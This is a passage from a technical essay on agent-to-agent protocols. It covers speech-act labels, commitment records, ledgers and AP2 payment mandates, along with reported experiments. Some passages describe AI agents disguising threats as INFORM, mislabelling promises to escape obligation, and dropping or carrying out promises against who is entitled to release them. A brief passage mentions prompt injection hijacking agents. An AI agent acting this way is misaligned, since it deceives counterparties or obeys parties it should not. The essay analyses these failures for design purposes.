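The paper includes a sample message that gives its protocol as "A2A/1.0" and has the fields "performative" (set to REQUEST), "sender_id" and "receiver_id", none of which are part of A2A. Fleming and colleagues also incorrectly write that A2A and MCP already implement an envelope that includes a performative. An older A2A field named "kind" distinguished messages from other objects, but Ghumare reports that version 1.0 removed it. The paper's claim that A2A's task requests and status updates correspond to speech acts is better supported,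 since several task states do.

The registry lists names without definitions, so a supplier that sends AGREE could be reporting an intention, as in FIPA's library, or taking on an obligation, as in Singh's account. The registry also has no label for promising or cancelling. A supplier can bind itself by proposing terms or agreeing to a request, but it has no obvious label for volunteering to replace faulty sensors or withdrawing an offer before the buyer accepts.

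Li, Liu and Yuen (2025), in *LLM Agent Communication Protocol (LACP) Requires Urgent Standardization*, propose a much shorter list, modelled on telecommunications standards. LACP has three core message types, each with mandatory fields:

| Type | Purpose | Mandatory fields | Optional fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLAN | express a high-level intent | intent identifier, role, text | graph operations |
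| ACT | call an external tool | intent identifier, tool call, parameters | deadline, cost cap |
| OBSERVE | return a result or status | intent identifier, status, output | metrics |

These types suit an agent directing tools better than they suit two companies making a deal. The buyer's order would be an ACT and the supplier's answer an OBSERVE, whether the supplier accepted the order, turned it down or quoted a different price. The difference would appear in the "status" or "output" field, whose values LACP's core doesn't fix. The deadline has a typed field, unlike in A2A, but that field is part of the request and doesn't show that the supplier agreed to the deadline.

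LACP signs every message, and Li and colleagues measured the added size and delay by sending 10,000 requests at each of three sizes. A 51-byte message grew to 306 bytes and a 1,964-byte message to 2,560, and each request took about 0.03 milliseconds longer. They ran both ends on one machine and compared signed LACP messages with plain unsigned ones, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the type field. A label alone would take up much less space than a signature. The extra data and processing time are therefore a weaker objection to labels than the work of agreeing on them.

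### What software can do with a label

A2A already checks the order of some events. In version 1.0, according to Ghumare, a server that sends a status update before it has created the task causes an error. Labels would allow similar checks on a negotiation. With Cisco's labels, a program could enforce rules such as these:

| Label | When it is legal | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| PROPOSE | no offer is open in the task | opens an offer |
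| COUNTER_PROPOSE | the other side has an open offer | closes that offer and opens a new one |
| ACCEPT | it names an open offer from the other side | closes the offer with a deal |
| REJECT | it names an open offer from the other side | closes the offer without a deal |
| INFORM, QUERY | at any time | nothing |

Suppose a fault makes the buyer's agent send its acceptance twice under different message identifiers. The checker finds that m-2 is no longer open and refuses the second ACCEPT, so the supplier doesn't ship 400 sensors. It would also refuse an ACCEPT from a buyer if the supplier had never made that buyer an offer. The checker needs only the labels and message identifiers to do this, so it works the same way whatever language the agents write in.

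Labels also help with routing. A supplier could send each QUERY to a cheap model with access to the catalogue, each PROPOSE to an agent with authority to negotiate, and each ACCEPT to a person if the order is large. Without labels, a model has to read every message first to decide where it goes, and it can mistakenly put an order in the queue for enquiries.

Some companies already sell software that checks extensions at the boundary between agents. Affinidi's *Protocol extension elements* describes a gateway that can reject requests that lack a required extension URI. This check shows only that the extension is present, not that the sender chose the right label.

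### When the label doesn't match the words

The same language model would normally write the supplier's text and choose its label, and the extension cannot make the two agree. Suppose the buyer's agent writes "Suppliers who turn down our price usually lose their place on our approved list" and labels it INFORM. The message is a threat, but it passes every check in the table because INFORM is always legal. The statement may even be true. Neither Cisco's list nor LACP's has a label for threats, and an agent that wanted to disguise a threat would be unlikely to use such a label.

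Promises go missing in the same way. The supplier's agent could write "You'll have all 200 by the 18th, don't worry", label it INFORM or leave the label off, and persuade the buyer's model to pay. If the sensors don't arrive, a program that searches the log for proposals and agreements will not find the promise. An agent that wants the benefit of a promise without the obligation has a reason to mislabel, though many mismatches will be honest. For example, "We can do 200 by the 18th" fits two labels well enough that a careful model might choose either.

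Two companies could agree in advance that only labelled promises bind them. The buyer's software would then release money only after receiving a PROPOSE. This protects the buyer without any judgement about what the supplier's model intended, but it only works if ordinary software controls the payment, because unlabelled prose could still persuade a model to pay. The rule also reduces flexibility somewhat, because a supplier's agent that made a good offer but omitted the label would have to repeat it.

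Even correct labels are weak evidence of sincerity. A lying agent would label its claim INFORM just as an honest one would, and a PROPOSE looks the same whether or not the supplier intends to deliver.

A label also has to be kept until somebody needs it. Under A2A's specification, the server decides which messages to keep in a task's history, and clients must not rely on messages to deliver critical information. The supplier's own PROPOSE might therefore be missing from the supplier's record. Affinidi's gateway can also strip chosen extensions from traffic in either direction, and the two companies' logs would then differ. Putting the labelled offer in an artifact is a partial remedy, since the specification recommends artifacts for results and they have metadata too. The buyer should keep its own copy in any case.

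### A test of typed offers

In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (August 2026), Oxford researchers Albayaydh and Zhao tested language models that bargain with typed messages. They wrote the message formats to fit inside A2A tasks and hope to contribute them to A2A as an extension. The bargaining format has three moves. An offer must include the proposed split and a deadline, an acceptance must name the offer it accepts, and a rejection must include a reason code. A program between the agents can check each message against these rules and return an invalid one to its sender. The short test program printed in the paper passes text directly between two model calls, without an A2A server, so the results probably concern the formats more than A2A itself.

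In the main task, two agents divided 100 units each of goods A and B. One agent valued A at 2 points a unit and B at 1, and the other had the opposite values. The best deal gives each agent all of the good it prefers, for 400 points in total, while splitting everything evenly yields only 300. Albayaydh and Zhao ran 30 trials under each of three conditions with two of Meta's Llama models:

| Model | Messages | Agreements in 30 trials | Average share of the 400 points, when agreed | Standard deviation, in percentage points |
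|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | free text | 27, or 29 after correction | 75.3% | 10.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | typed | 30 | 75.8% | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | typed and checked | 30 | 78.2% | 8.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | free text | 28 | 76.1% | 9.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | typed | 30 | 83.5% | 6.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | typed and checked | 30 | 82.8% | 5.8 |

Albayaydh and Zhao made the correction after reading the three failed free-text trials of the smaller model. In two, the scoring program had missed a deal because one agent never wrote the word "ACCEPT" or put it on the same line as the numbers. Counting these deals raised the baseline from 90% to about 97%. An earlier run with a faulty parser had measured 70%, which would have made typed messages look far more useful than they were. Albayaydh and Zhao don't report the same check for Llama 4 Scout, so its two failures may also include scoring errors.

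With only one or two failures in 30 trials, the difference in agreement rates could easily be due to chance. It is more interesting that Llama 4 Scout made better deals with typed messages, but the types may not be the cause. Those agents also received rules about taking turns and making offers item by item, which could have prompted them to look for trades. The smaller model's results varied more when types were added alone, and became more consistent only when the program checked the messages.

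The misread trials are stronger evidence for typing than the averages. Two agents had agreed in plain English, but software couldn't detect the agreement, which a typed acceptance would have made clear. In the third failed trial, an agent added "ACCEPT" to its own counter-offer. Requiring an acceptance to name the other side's open offer would have caught this error.

A second task was a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid doesn't set the price it pays, so its best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to it. All the auctions used typed and checked messages. Each model was tested in 30 auctions, and the item always went to the bidder that valued it most. Llama 4 Scout's winning agent bid its exact value of 90 every time. Llama 3.1 8B's did so only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100.

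This split shows that correctly typed messages can contain different numbers depending on the model behind them. It is weaker evidence about honesty. The smaller model's winning bids averaged only about one point below the true value, and some were above it, which looks more like imprecision than deliberate underbidding. With the next bidder at 65, a truthful bid of 90 and a bid of 75 would both win at the same price. A bid is also an offer to pay, so a bidder who offers less than the item is worth to it has not asserted anything false. Albayaydh and Zhao could measure truthfulness only because they had written the true values into the prompts, and an outsider watching a real auction would not know those values.

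In the third task, three agents had to divide five jobs within six rounds. They succeeded in 1 of 24 trials before the researchers ran out of their daily allowance of model calls. A programming mistake had given every group the same strict instructions to use typed messages, so there was no free-text group for comparison, and the trials can't show whether typed messages made the task harder.

Both models are well behind the leading models of late 2026, which may make fewer mistakes of the "ACCEPT" kind. Albayaydh and Zhao acknowledge that their checker can't detect manipulation in the wording when every field it checks is valid, and better models wouldn't change that.

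### Is a fixed list worth having?

FIPA had 22 labels, Cisco proposes 11, and LACP has three. Disputes over such lists are predictable, and a draft of FIPA's library included sections on how to maintain it and on criteria for admitting new labels. In one example in Cisco's paper, an agent asks for clarification with REQUEST-CLARIFY, which isn't in the paper's own registry. In a later example, an agent uses QUERY for the same purpose.

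Changing a list of labels is also awkward. Under A2A's rules, a change that breaks compatibility requires a new URI, and a server may not fall back to another version by itself. A buyer that requests only version 2 of the labels will get none from a supplier that has only version 1. The buyer can list both URIs in its header, but its developers then have to maintain both. Header names can also differ. A2UI, an extension for sending user interfaces, still documents the header under its older name, X-A2A-Extensions. This does little harm there, because A2UI doesn't need explicit activation.

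In *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (2026), Rachel Neriya Schifter of Eon, a cloud data company, describes running a private extension that attaches sources, their freshness and other caveats to an agent's answers. Separately deployed agents disagree about the extension's format "all the time", and when they do, Eon's software silently drops the extra data and shows the text. That is sensible for a note about sources, but dropping a speech-act label would leave the buyer with a promise in prose and no record of its force, so a label extension should reject the message instead. Schifter also complains that developers have nowhere to look up what an extension's URI means. A2A's guide tells authors to publish the specification at the URI itself, but that evidently hasn't been enough.

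Some messages won't fit any list of labels. A supplier's agent might write "I can't approve that price, but my manager probably will", which is more than information but less than an offer. If the agent must choose a label, INFORM is the safe one, and Singh criticized the older languages for overuse of that label.

One option is to label only the moves that create or end obligations and leave the rest as prose. Albayaydh and Zhao mention other researchers who separate binding offers from free text when they train models to trade. Negotiation also lacks a standard. Agents Unleashed's *Where Agents Make the Deal* points out that AP2 can prove a payment was authorised but doesn't standardise how agents exchange concessions or end a negotiation.

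Another reply is to define each label by the commitment it creates, as Singh does. Two companies can then use different names and translate between them. The buyer's ACCEPT would be equivalent to the supplier's AGREE whenever both commit the supplier to the same delivery. The companies could still disagree about what each label commits them to, and they would do better to resolve that before they trade.

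Language models also make new labels easier to adopt, because a model can read a definition that a programmer would have had to implement for an agent in 2000. But the program that rejects invalid ACCEPT messages still needs an exact rule, and two models may interpret the same definition differently.

A short list of labels seems better than a complete one. For the sensor order, labels for proposing, accepting, rejecting, withdrawing and promising would cover the important moves, and the agents could discuss everything else freely. An ACCEPT that refers to m-2 would make clear which offer the buyer accepted, though software would still have to find the quantity, price and delivery date in m-2's prose.

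## The commitment record: its fields, its life cycle and who may change it

A commitment record stores the terms of a promise in fields and tracks what later happens to the promise. Software would then not have to search m-2's prose for the quantity and the date. The record has to outlast the conversation because the supplier has two weeks to deliver, but its agent closes the A2A task within about an hour.

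### A record for the sensor order

This is what a record of the supplier's promise might look like on 4 December, just after the buyer has paid and named building C:

```json
{
  "id": "c-1",
  "version": 2,
  "debtor": "supplier.example",
  "creditor": "buyer.example",
  "antecedent": {
    "event": "payment", "amount": 3000, "currency": "EUR",
    "by": "2026-12-04T23:00:00Z"
  },
  "consequent": {
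    "event": "delivery", "product": "TS-4", "quantity": 200,
    "place": "Lyon, building C"
  },
  "deadline": "2026-12-18T17:00:00Z",
  "evidence": {
    "antecedent": "receipt from the payment service",
    "consequent": "arrival scan of 200 units at building C"
  },
  "status": "due",
  "messages": [
    { "id": "m-2", "hash": "7c1e..." },
    { "id": "m-3", "hash": "b90a..." }
  ],
  "tasks": ["task-81"],
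  "history": [
    { "status": "conditional", "at": "2026-12-04T10:02:00Z", "cause": "m-2" },
    { "status": "due", "at": "2026-12-04T10:07:00Z", "cause": "payment" }
  ]
}
```

The record names companies as debtor and creditor because either may replace its agent before the 18th. Liu (2026) makes a similar choice for personal assistants in *The Civilization Framework*, where the lasting party is a person together with their records, because an agent instance is short-lived and cannot bear responsibility.

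The supplier wrote only "by the 18th", but a deadline that software can check needs an hour and a time zone. The evidence field specifies in advance what will count as payment and as delivery. Without it, the supplier could cite a dispatch note as proof of delivery, the buyer could object that the goods hadn't arrived, and both could claim to be following the record.

Each link to a message contains a hash, a short code computed from the message's text. If anyone alters the text, the hash changes. Eberhardt and Habiba (2026), in *From Conversations to Commitments*, require an acceptance to identify the exact version of the offer by its hash. They describe a buyer whose compliance check covered one offer and whose agent then accepted a revised one. Both events appear in the logs, but nothing shows that anyone checked the terms the buyer accepted. In the sensor order, version 1 of the record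 did not specify the building, and version 2 adds it.

Their offers also state cancellation terms and any conditional charges, so that the buyer's software can calculate the most the buyer could owe. If the software can't calculate that amount, it doesn't accept the offer automatically. A supplier that adds "plus shipping at cost" would therefore have to wait for a person to decide, even if the buyer would be happy to pay the shipping.

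The two companies must also agree on which message creates the commitment, and published designs differ. In *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2025), a seller's offer already creates one. In *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026), nobody owes the work until the other side accepts the proposal. Eberhardt and Habiba add a third step, in which the seller confirms after setting the goods aside.

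The choice matters here because the buyer paid after m-2 but before sending its acceptance in m-3. If offers bind, the payment made delivery due at once. If only acceptance binds, the supplier held 3,000 euros for a few minutes without owing anything. If the seller must confirm, whether the supplier owes delivery depends on whether "They should be with you by the 18th" counts as a confirmation. The record above treats offers as binding, which protects a buyer who pays early but requires suppliers to be careful about what they label PROPOSE.

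### The life cycle

A commitment changes status only when certain events occur. For the sensor order, the rules could be:

| From | Event | To | Whose word or evidence counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| no record | the supplier makes its offer | conditional | the supplier |
| conditional | the buyer pays in time | due | the payment service's receipt |
| conditional | the time for payment runs out | expired | the clock and the lack of a receipt |
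| conditional | the supplier withdraws its offer before payment | cancelled | the supplier |
| conditional or due | the buyer lets the supplier off | released | the buyer, or someone it has authorised |
| due | 200 sensors arrive by the deadline | fulfilled | the arrival scan |
| due | the deadline passes without them | breached | the clock and the lack of a scan |
| conditional or due | another firm takes over the supplier's duty | delegated | the supplier, the new firm and the buyer |
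| conditional or due | the buyer passes its claim to another firm | assigned | the buyer, with notice to the supplier |

Once delivery is due, the supplier can no longer cancel on its own. It can warn the buyer that it won't deliver, but the record still becomes "breached" at the deadline unless the buyer releases the supplier. When a commitment is delegated or assigned, a new record with the new party replaces the old one.

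A supplier that hires a courier still owes the buyer the sensors, so this is not delegation in this sense. The courier takes on its own commitment to the supplier. Nguyen and colleagues build their whole system on this arrangement. An agent that passes on part of its work keeps its original commitment and must monitor the new one. If the courier loses the parcel, the supplier has to find another way to deliver.

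Their records have nine statuses, and they tested how much the life cycle contributes. Sixteen copies of GPT-5.4, each with only some of the necessary tools, worked through a benchmark of office tasks in which some of the tools fail. The agents scored 72.8 with the full system and 56.6 without the life cycle. A second score, which combines reporting failures, reacting to them, fixing them and completing the task, fell from 82.8 to 47.8. These results show that tracking status helps a team get work done, but the agents all shared one goal, so it remains untested how well the statuses would work between companies with opposing interests.

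Software can also calculate the status instead of letting an agent set it. *Tosca* (2017) describes a language, Cupid, that calculates it from the messages agents exchange. In its example, a merchant's quote creates a commitment, the customer has ten units of time to pay, and the merchant then has five to ship. The commitment expires if the customer doesn't pay in time, and is violated if the merchant doesn't then ship in time. Anyone with the same messages and the same clock gets the same status, so storing it in the record is only a convenience.

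In Cupid, one commitment can also depend on what happens to another. The supplier could promise a refund of 300 euros if it delivers late:

C(supplier, buyer, c-1 is breached, supplier refunds 300 euros)

The breach of the first commitment is the antecedent of the second, so the refund becomes due without a new negotiation.

### One order on time, one order late

The same order can end in two ways:

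| Time (UTC) | If the sensors arrive on time | If they arrive late |
|---|---|---|
| 4 December, 10:02 | the offer creates c-1, which is conditional | the same |
| 4 December, 10:07 | the buyer pays and c-1 becomes due | the same |
| 4 December, 11:15 | the supplier's agent sets task-81 to "completed", and c-1 is still due | the same |
| 17 December, 14:30 | a scan shows 200 units at building C, and c-1 is fulfilled | no scan, and c-1 is still due |
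| 18 December, 17:00 | no change | the deadline passes and c-1 is breached |
| 22 December, 09:00 | no change | a scan shows 200 units, and c-1 remains breached with a note of the late delivery |

Task-81 reaches a terminal state at 11:15 on 4 December, but the commitment, c-1, stays open until the sensors arrive or the deadline passes. According to *life of a task*, a page of A2A documentation, any follow-up begins a new interaction, which can share the old one's context identifier and refer back to the old task. The buyer can't subscribe to updates on task-81 after 11:15, because Google Cloud's reference specifies an error for that request.

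Leaving the task open until delivery would help in this case, but tasks and commitments don't match one to one. The buyer might change the delivery address in a second task and complain in a third, all about the same 200 sensors. One task might also produce two commitments, one to deliver and one to send a tax invoice. The record therefore lists its related tasks and has its own status.

In the system Nguyen and colleagues built, an agent's report that it has finished does not change the commitment's status. The agent that asked for the work first checks the evidence against the criterion the two agreed on. Weak evidence doesn't count as a breach, because the work may need more time. Between companies, this rule would create the opposite problem to A2A's, where the debtor alone decides when a task is complete. The creditor alone would decide, so a buyer that no longer wanted the sensors could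 refuse to confirm their arrival. A scan by an independent carrier would leave less to either side's discretion.

### Checking a plan before and after it runs

*GenCoord* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that checks commitments before the agents act and again afterwards. Two agents cooperate in the video game Minecraft, and each has information the other lacks. In one task, agent A knows that someone has ordered a crafting table, and agent B knows which of them is supposed to make it. A proposes steps for both agents, such as handing over planks and turning them into a table.

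Before anything runs, a program checks that the two agents' plans agree on who acts, which items change hands and how many, and that the steps do not depend on one another in a circle. If the plans fit together, it creates a pair of commitments:

C(A, B, true, A hands over the planks)

C(B, A, B has received the planks, B delivers the table)

Afterwards the program inspects the agents' inventories and the game world. It records the handover as an event, so A's commitment still counts as fulfilled after B has used up the planks. The sensor record specifies an arrival scan for the same reason. A stock count a week later would miss 50 of the sensors if the buyer's engineers had already installed them.

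Zhu and colleagues compared three ways of writing the proposals, using a small language model that they had trained and ran locally. All three succeeded in all 128 test tasks, and a separate timing sample gave these costs:

| Format | Tokens the model generated | Bytes sent between agents | Median time to reach a commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| compact code | 78.6 | 76.3 | 2.27 seconds |
| JSON with the same fields | 267.6 | 303.4 | 7.07 seconds |
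| free-form dialogue | 265.8 | 1,061.1 | 7.13 seconds |

JSON saved almost no time over conversation, because the model still had to write out every field name. Records like c-1 could have the same problem. The model would write less if it supplied only the values that vary and ordinary software built the JSON around them. With a larger model from DeepSeek, the compact code succeeded in 768 of 768 trials and dialogue in 766, but dialogue used 2.8 times as many output tokens. The compact code also cut the average time to reach a commitment by 30.4%.

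Another experiment by Zhu and colleagues showed that agents can fulfil their commitments without doing the right job. The researchers gave the agents misleading feedback about who should do the crafting. In 480 trials, the agents formed 403 commitments and fulfilled all of them. The product reached its destination each time, but no trial met the original task because the wrong agent had made the product. Similarly, if the buyer mistakenly ordered TS-4 sensors when its engineers needed a different model, the supplier would fulfil c-1 by delivering 200 units on time, but they would be useless.

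GenCoord's agents had a common set of skills, reliable messages and no reason to cheat each other. The checking program could also inspect every chest. No program can inspect both a supplier's warehouse and a buyer's loading bay that way, so a commercial version would depend on reported evidence.

### Records for assertions

An assertion needs a different record, because its speaker owes a defence of the claim and not a delivery. Suppose the buyer's agent asks whether the sensors can stand heat, and the supplier's agent answers in m-6 that they work up to 125 °C. The record might be:

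```json
{
  "id": "a-1",
  "speaker": "supplier.example",
  "audience": "buyer.example",
  "claim": { "product": "TS-4", "maxTemperatureC": 125 },
  "source": "TS-4 data sheet, revision 3",
  "verification": "copied from source, not tested",
  "ifChallenged": { "duty": "justify or retract", "withinHours": 48 },
  "status": "standing",
  "message": "m-6"
}
```

If the buyer challenges the claim, its status becomes "challenged". The supplier then has 48 hours to produce the data sheet, which makes the claim "justified", or to withdraw it, which makes it "retracted". If the supplier does neither, the status becomes "unanswered". The record should keep a retracted claim, with the dates it was made and retracted, because the buyer may have relied on it between those dates. If the data sheet is wrong, the supplier can justify having made the claim but may still have to retract it.

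The source and verification fields resemble those in Liu's framework, where each claim also carries a confidence grade and an instruction to treat it as something to test. In 1,908 trials, Liu tested how readily one model adopted another agent's answer. When the model could only search the web, it adopted a wrong answer in 54.2% of trials if that answer arrived first, and in 31.6% if the model had already committed to its own. When it could also open pages and run code, it adopted a wrong answer that arrived first in only 4.2% of trials. Whether the labels helped depended on which questions Liu analyzed. Liu calls all the results exploratory because a planned check on the model's use of its tools failed. They suggest that a source field is more useful if the buyer's agent can open the data sheet than if it can only read that one exists.

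Ben Khaled and Monticolo (2026), in *G2CP*, go further and make every assertion repeatable. Their agents help with industrial maintenance and share a knowledge graph, a database of items and the links between them. To find a repair procedure, one agent tells another to start at bearing B-4521, follow the links named "addressed by" for one step and return what it finds. The answer carries the label INFORM, which creates this commitment:

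C(sender, receiver, true, the reported data is in the shared graph)

The receiver can check the commitment by running the same operation, and an auditor can do so later if someone has kept the graph as it stood at the time. In tests on 500 constructed scenarios and 21 real maintenance cases, the agents used 73% fewer tokens between them than agents writing free text, and completed tasks with 34% higher accuracy.

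The check establishes that a claim matches the graph, but the graph may be wrong. One agent links two things in the graph when they often occur together. If a part failed in 20 cases and a temperature anomaly accompanied 15 of them, the agent can link the two with a confidence of 0.75. From then on, any claim that reports the link passes the check, even if the pattern was a coincidence.

G2CP also lets a REQUEST commit its receiver to return a result or an error without the receiver's acceptance, which Singh normally requires. This is reasonable among four agents in one system, but a buyer and a supplier would want to keep the right to refuse. They would also be unlikely to open their whole databases to each other, but they could share a small graph of data sheets and prices and check claims about that data in the same way.

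### Who may end a commitment

The supplier owes the sensors to the buyer, so only the buyer, or someone it has authorised, can release the supplier from c-1. Rank makes no difference, so even a junior clerk can waive the delivery if the buyer has put that clerk in charge of the order. Replacing an agent doesn't end the commitment. According to *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026), withdrawing an agent's authority limits what it may do in future but does not erase obligations it has already created with permission. The supplier therefore still owes 200 sensors if it shuts down its sales agent on 5 December.

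*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen et al., 2026) tests whether language models follow this rule in a simulated company chat. Alice asks her team's shared assistant to book a room once the agenda is final, and the assistant promises to do so. Later, Alice, a colleague she has put in charge, another colleague, her manager or a bot may try to cancel. The sender may cancel outright, hint at it, relay that Alice no longer needs the room, or claim that the room is closed. Finally, a notice announces that the agenda is ready, and the assistant either books the room or doesn't.

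The researchers combined 15 such situations with eight kinds of promise, three wordings, a short or long wait, and the presence or absence of a written policy, for 1,440 episodes in total. They used two kinds of promise to tune the test and reported results on the other six, which account for 1,080 episodes. Under the written policy, only the requester or someone they name may cancel, and the assistant should check with the requester if anyone else tries.

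An assistant can fail in two opposite ways. It can drop a promise on the word of someone not entitled to release it, or carry out a promise after a proper release. An assistant that ignored every cancellation would never make the first mistake, and one that obeyed every cancellation would never make the second, so a test has to measure both. The six models had these error rates, in percent:

| Model | Dropped without entitlement, no policy | The same, with policy | Carried out after release, no policy | The same, with policy | Dropped though nobody cancelled, no policy |
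|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 18 | 13 | 67 | 62 | 8 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 19 | 5 | 53 | 43 | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61 | 56 | 32 | 25 | 64 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64 | 21 | 4 | 8 | 31 |
| gpt-6-luna | 58 | 24 | 21 | 49 | 36 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 28 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 17 |

Llama dropped promises about as often in the last column, where nobody had cancelled them, as in the first, so it was mostly forgetting them. Some of the other drops came from a flaw in the test, because one request asked the assistant to post an announcement without supplying the text. All of gpt-6.1-sol's drops in the last column come from that request.

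Two of the smaller models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma, tended to acknowledge Alice's cancellation and then book the room anyway a few messages later. Two of the more capable models kept track of cancellations but accepted them from almost anyone. Without the policy, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise after a colleague's direct request in 89% of runs, and gpt-6.1-sol did so in 83%. Most models also obeyed a colleague who said to go ahead after Alice had cancelled. Only gpt-6.1-sol usually did not, acting on such a message in 8% of runs.

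With the written policy, the more capable models mostly stopped dropping promises on a stranger's word. The policy helped little when models had lost track of the release, and gpt-6-luna carried out released promises more often with it than without it. A record that never changes status can be worse than no record. When Wei and colleagues gave the models a note of who was owed what, without the status of each commitment, three of them carried out released promises more often. Gemma did so in 74% of runs, up from 53%. The note kept listing a commitment to Alice as if it were still open after she had cancelled it.

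In a further test, the models kept their own ledgers. They could add a promise, mark it open, released, done or on hold, and note who had caused the change. The researchers left out gpt-6.1-sol, which never carried out a released promise. They scored the others on strict accuracy, which requires the right action and, in some situations, telling the creditor about it:

| Model | Neither | Policy only | Ledger only | Both |
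|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32% | 44% | 33% | 48% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 36% | 59% | 35% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 35% | 27% | 40% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 35% | 63% | 39% | 73% |
| gpt-6-luna | 29% | 49% | 43% | 83% |

With the ledger alone, four of the five models almost never carried out released promises. But without the policy, they recorded invalid cancellations as releases in 42% to 85% of runs, and then acted on those mistaken entries. With both the ledger and the policy, gpt-6-luna recorded no invalid releases, and its accuracy was 83%, compared with 49% with the policy alone. The other four models were also more accurate with both than with the policy alone, but those differences could be due to chance. The scores may be slightly too high, because the model that judged whether the assistant had informed the creditor was more lenient than a human annotator.

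The test took place in a team chat with scripted people, not between agents of two organisations, and only the creditor answered the assistant's questions. The researchers wrote both the promise and its first ledger entry, so the test doesn't show whether models would record their promises unprompted. The assistant gained nothing by dropping a promise, whereas a supplier's agent that hears "I think they've changed their minds about the sensors" might save its company the cost of shipping 200 units by believing it. For c-1, ordinary software should accept a release only from the buyer's authorised account and treat any other report of a release as a reason to ask.

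### Where to keep the ledger

A ledger like the one gpt-6-luna kept is easy to keep up, because the debtor just writes down what it owes. It helps an agent remember its commitments, but a supplier that controls the only copy can change "breached" to "released" without the buyer's knowledge. The buyer can keep a copy too, or both companies can use one held by a third party, such as an online marketplace. A third party gives each commitment a single official status and can refuse improper changes, but it also learns the companies' prices, charges for its work and has to be trustworthy.

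Eberhardt and Habiba of IBM describe a case that limits how widely companies can share a ledger. In their design study, an airline needs 300 rooms for stranded passengers and negotiates with three hotels. Each company keeps its own account of money or rooms, and the airline and each hotel exchange signed records of their deal. The hotels compete, so none may see another's price or learn how many rooms the airline still lacks. The shared ledger therefore splits into three separate records, and only the airline can see all of them. A buyer that asks three suppliers for sensors would be in the same position. The commercial part of the design has not been built, but the need for secrecy would split the ledger whatever software the companies chose.

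Copies of the record can differ just because a message is late. In their toolsuite paper, Chopra and colleagues point out that a seller waiting for payment cannot tell whether the buyer's message is stuck in the network or the buyer never sent one. Their software lets the seller's agent send up to five daily reminders. Repeated messages do no harm because an agent that receives the same information twice doesn't treat it as a second order.

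Silence is riskier when an agent treats it as a release. In the hotel case, the airline accepts 120 rooms at 600 dirhams each and sets aside 72,000 dirhams. If it hears nothing by the hotel's deadline, the hotel may have let the offer lapse, or it may have confirmed the booking in a message that hasn't arrived. Eberhardt and Habiba require the airline to keep the money aside until it receives a confirmation or a notice that the offer is closed. When they removed this rule from a small computer model of the process, the airline could spend the money elsewhere while still owing it to the hotel. The drawback of the rule is that money may sit idle during a network failure.

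Sometimes both companies have all the messages and still disagree. Liu's design records the commitment in both sides' ledgers and requires each side to countersign any change of status. If they disagree, or if one side doesn't answer within an agreed time, the people responsible receive both accounts side by side. Each entry contains a hash of the previous one, and the parties regularly sign each other's latest entry, so neither can change its earlier entries undetected. Liu has a working version for one person's agents, but connecting different people's systems is still a proposal.

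Countersigning suits a release or a confirmed delivery, where the buyer gives something up by signing. It suits a breach less well, because a supplier that has missed its deadline has a strong incentive not to sign. Liu treats the refusal itself as evidence. Cupid would calculate the breach from the deadline and the missing scan, which needs no signature if both sides accept the scan as evidence.

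If they don't, the ledgers should show the commitment as disputed and keep both versions. Suppose the supplier's dispatch note lists 200 sensors and the scan at building C counts 190. The records narrow the dispute to ten sensors, but someone still has to find out whether those ten were packed.

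## Signed mandates in agent commerce

The hashes in c-1 would reveal an altered message, but they don't show that either company agreed to the record. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, adds signatures to agents' purchases. It comes closer to commitment records than any other published agent standard. Its basic document is the mandate, a signed credential stating what an agent may buy or pay for.

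AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes version 0.2, which has two kinds of mandate, a Checkout Mandate for the goods and a Payment Mandate for the money. Each is open while the agent shops within limits the user has approved, and closed once it refers to a specific purchase.

Many pages, including AP2's own page on its A2A extension, still describe version 0.1, which had an Intent Mandate, a Cart Mandate and a Payment Mandate. The sample Intent Mandate on AP2's page contains the sentence "I'd like some cool red shoes in my size" and leaves the merchant and product fields empty. Software can't check a purchase against "cool", so version 0.2 relies on typed limits such as product identifiers and a maximum price. However, none of the limits that version 0.2 defines can require a purchase to be refundable, as the old mandate could.

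### Signatures and selective disclosure

A digital signature uses two keys, a secret key that only the signer should have and a public key that anyone may see. Software computes the signature from the secret key and the document. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature fits the document. If somebody changes a price in the signed document from 199 to 189 dollars, the check fails. A valid signature therefore shows that this exact text was signed with the secret key, though possibly by someone who stole the key.

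Normally a reader needs the whole document to check its signature. This is a problem if a user has approved two shops and doesn't want either to know about the other. With selective disclosure, the signed document lists a hash for each shop in place of its name. The agent shows each shop only its own entry, and the shop hashes it and finds the result in the signed list. Each hash also covers a random string, because otherwise a shop could hash its competitors' names and look for a match. AP2 also allows fake hashes in the list, so that a shop can't tell how many others the user approved.

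### One purchase, step by step

In an example from AP2's documentation, an agent buys a pair of limited-edition gold trainers, women's size 9, after its user has left. Before leaving, the user tells the agent what to buy, and the agent drafts two open mandates. A "trusted surface", such as a screen in a wallet app, displays the drafts, checks the user's identity (with a fingerprint, say) and signs the drafts. The surface must run on ordinary code, because AP2 treats every agent as a potential attacker and assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a language model.

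The agent then fills a cart, and the merchant returns signed terms, which AP2 calls the checkout. If the terms fall within the user's limits, the agent signs the closed mandates with its own key. The open mandates contain the matching public key, so no other agent can use them. In the sample, the agent signs the closed mandates 13 and 19 seconds after the user's approval.

The Payment Mandates go to a credential provider, such as a digital wallet, which checks them and issues a payment token. The agent passes the token and the Checkout Mandates to the merchant. The merchant compares the goods with the user's limits and asks its payment processor to take the money. The whole purchase produces seven signed documents:

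| Document | Signer | Main contents | Who receives it |
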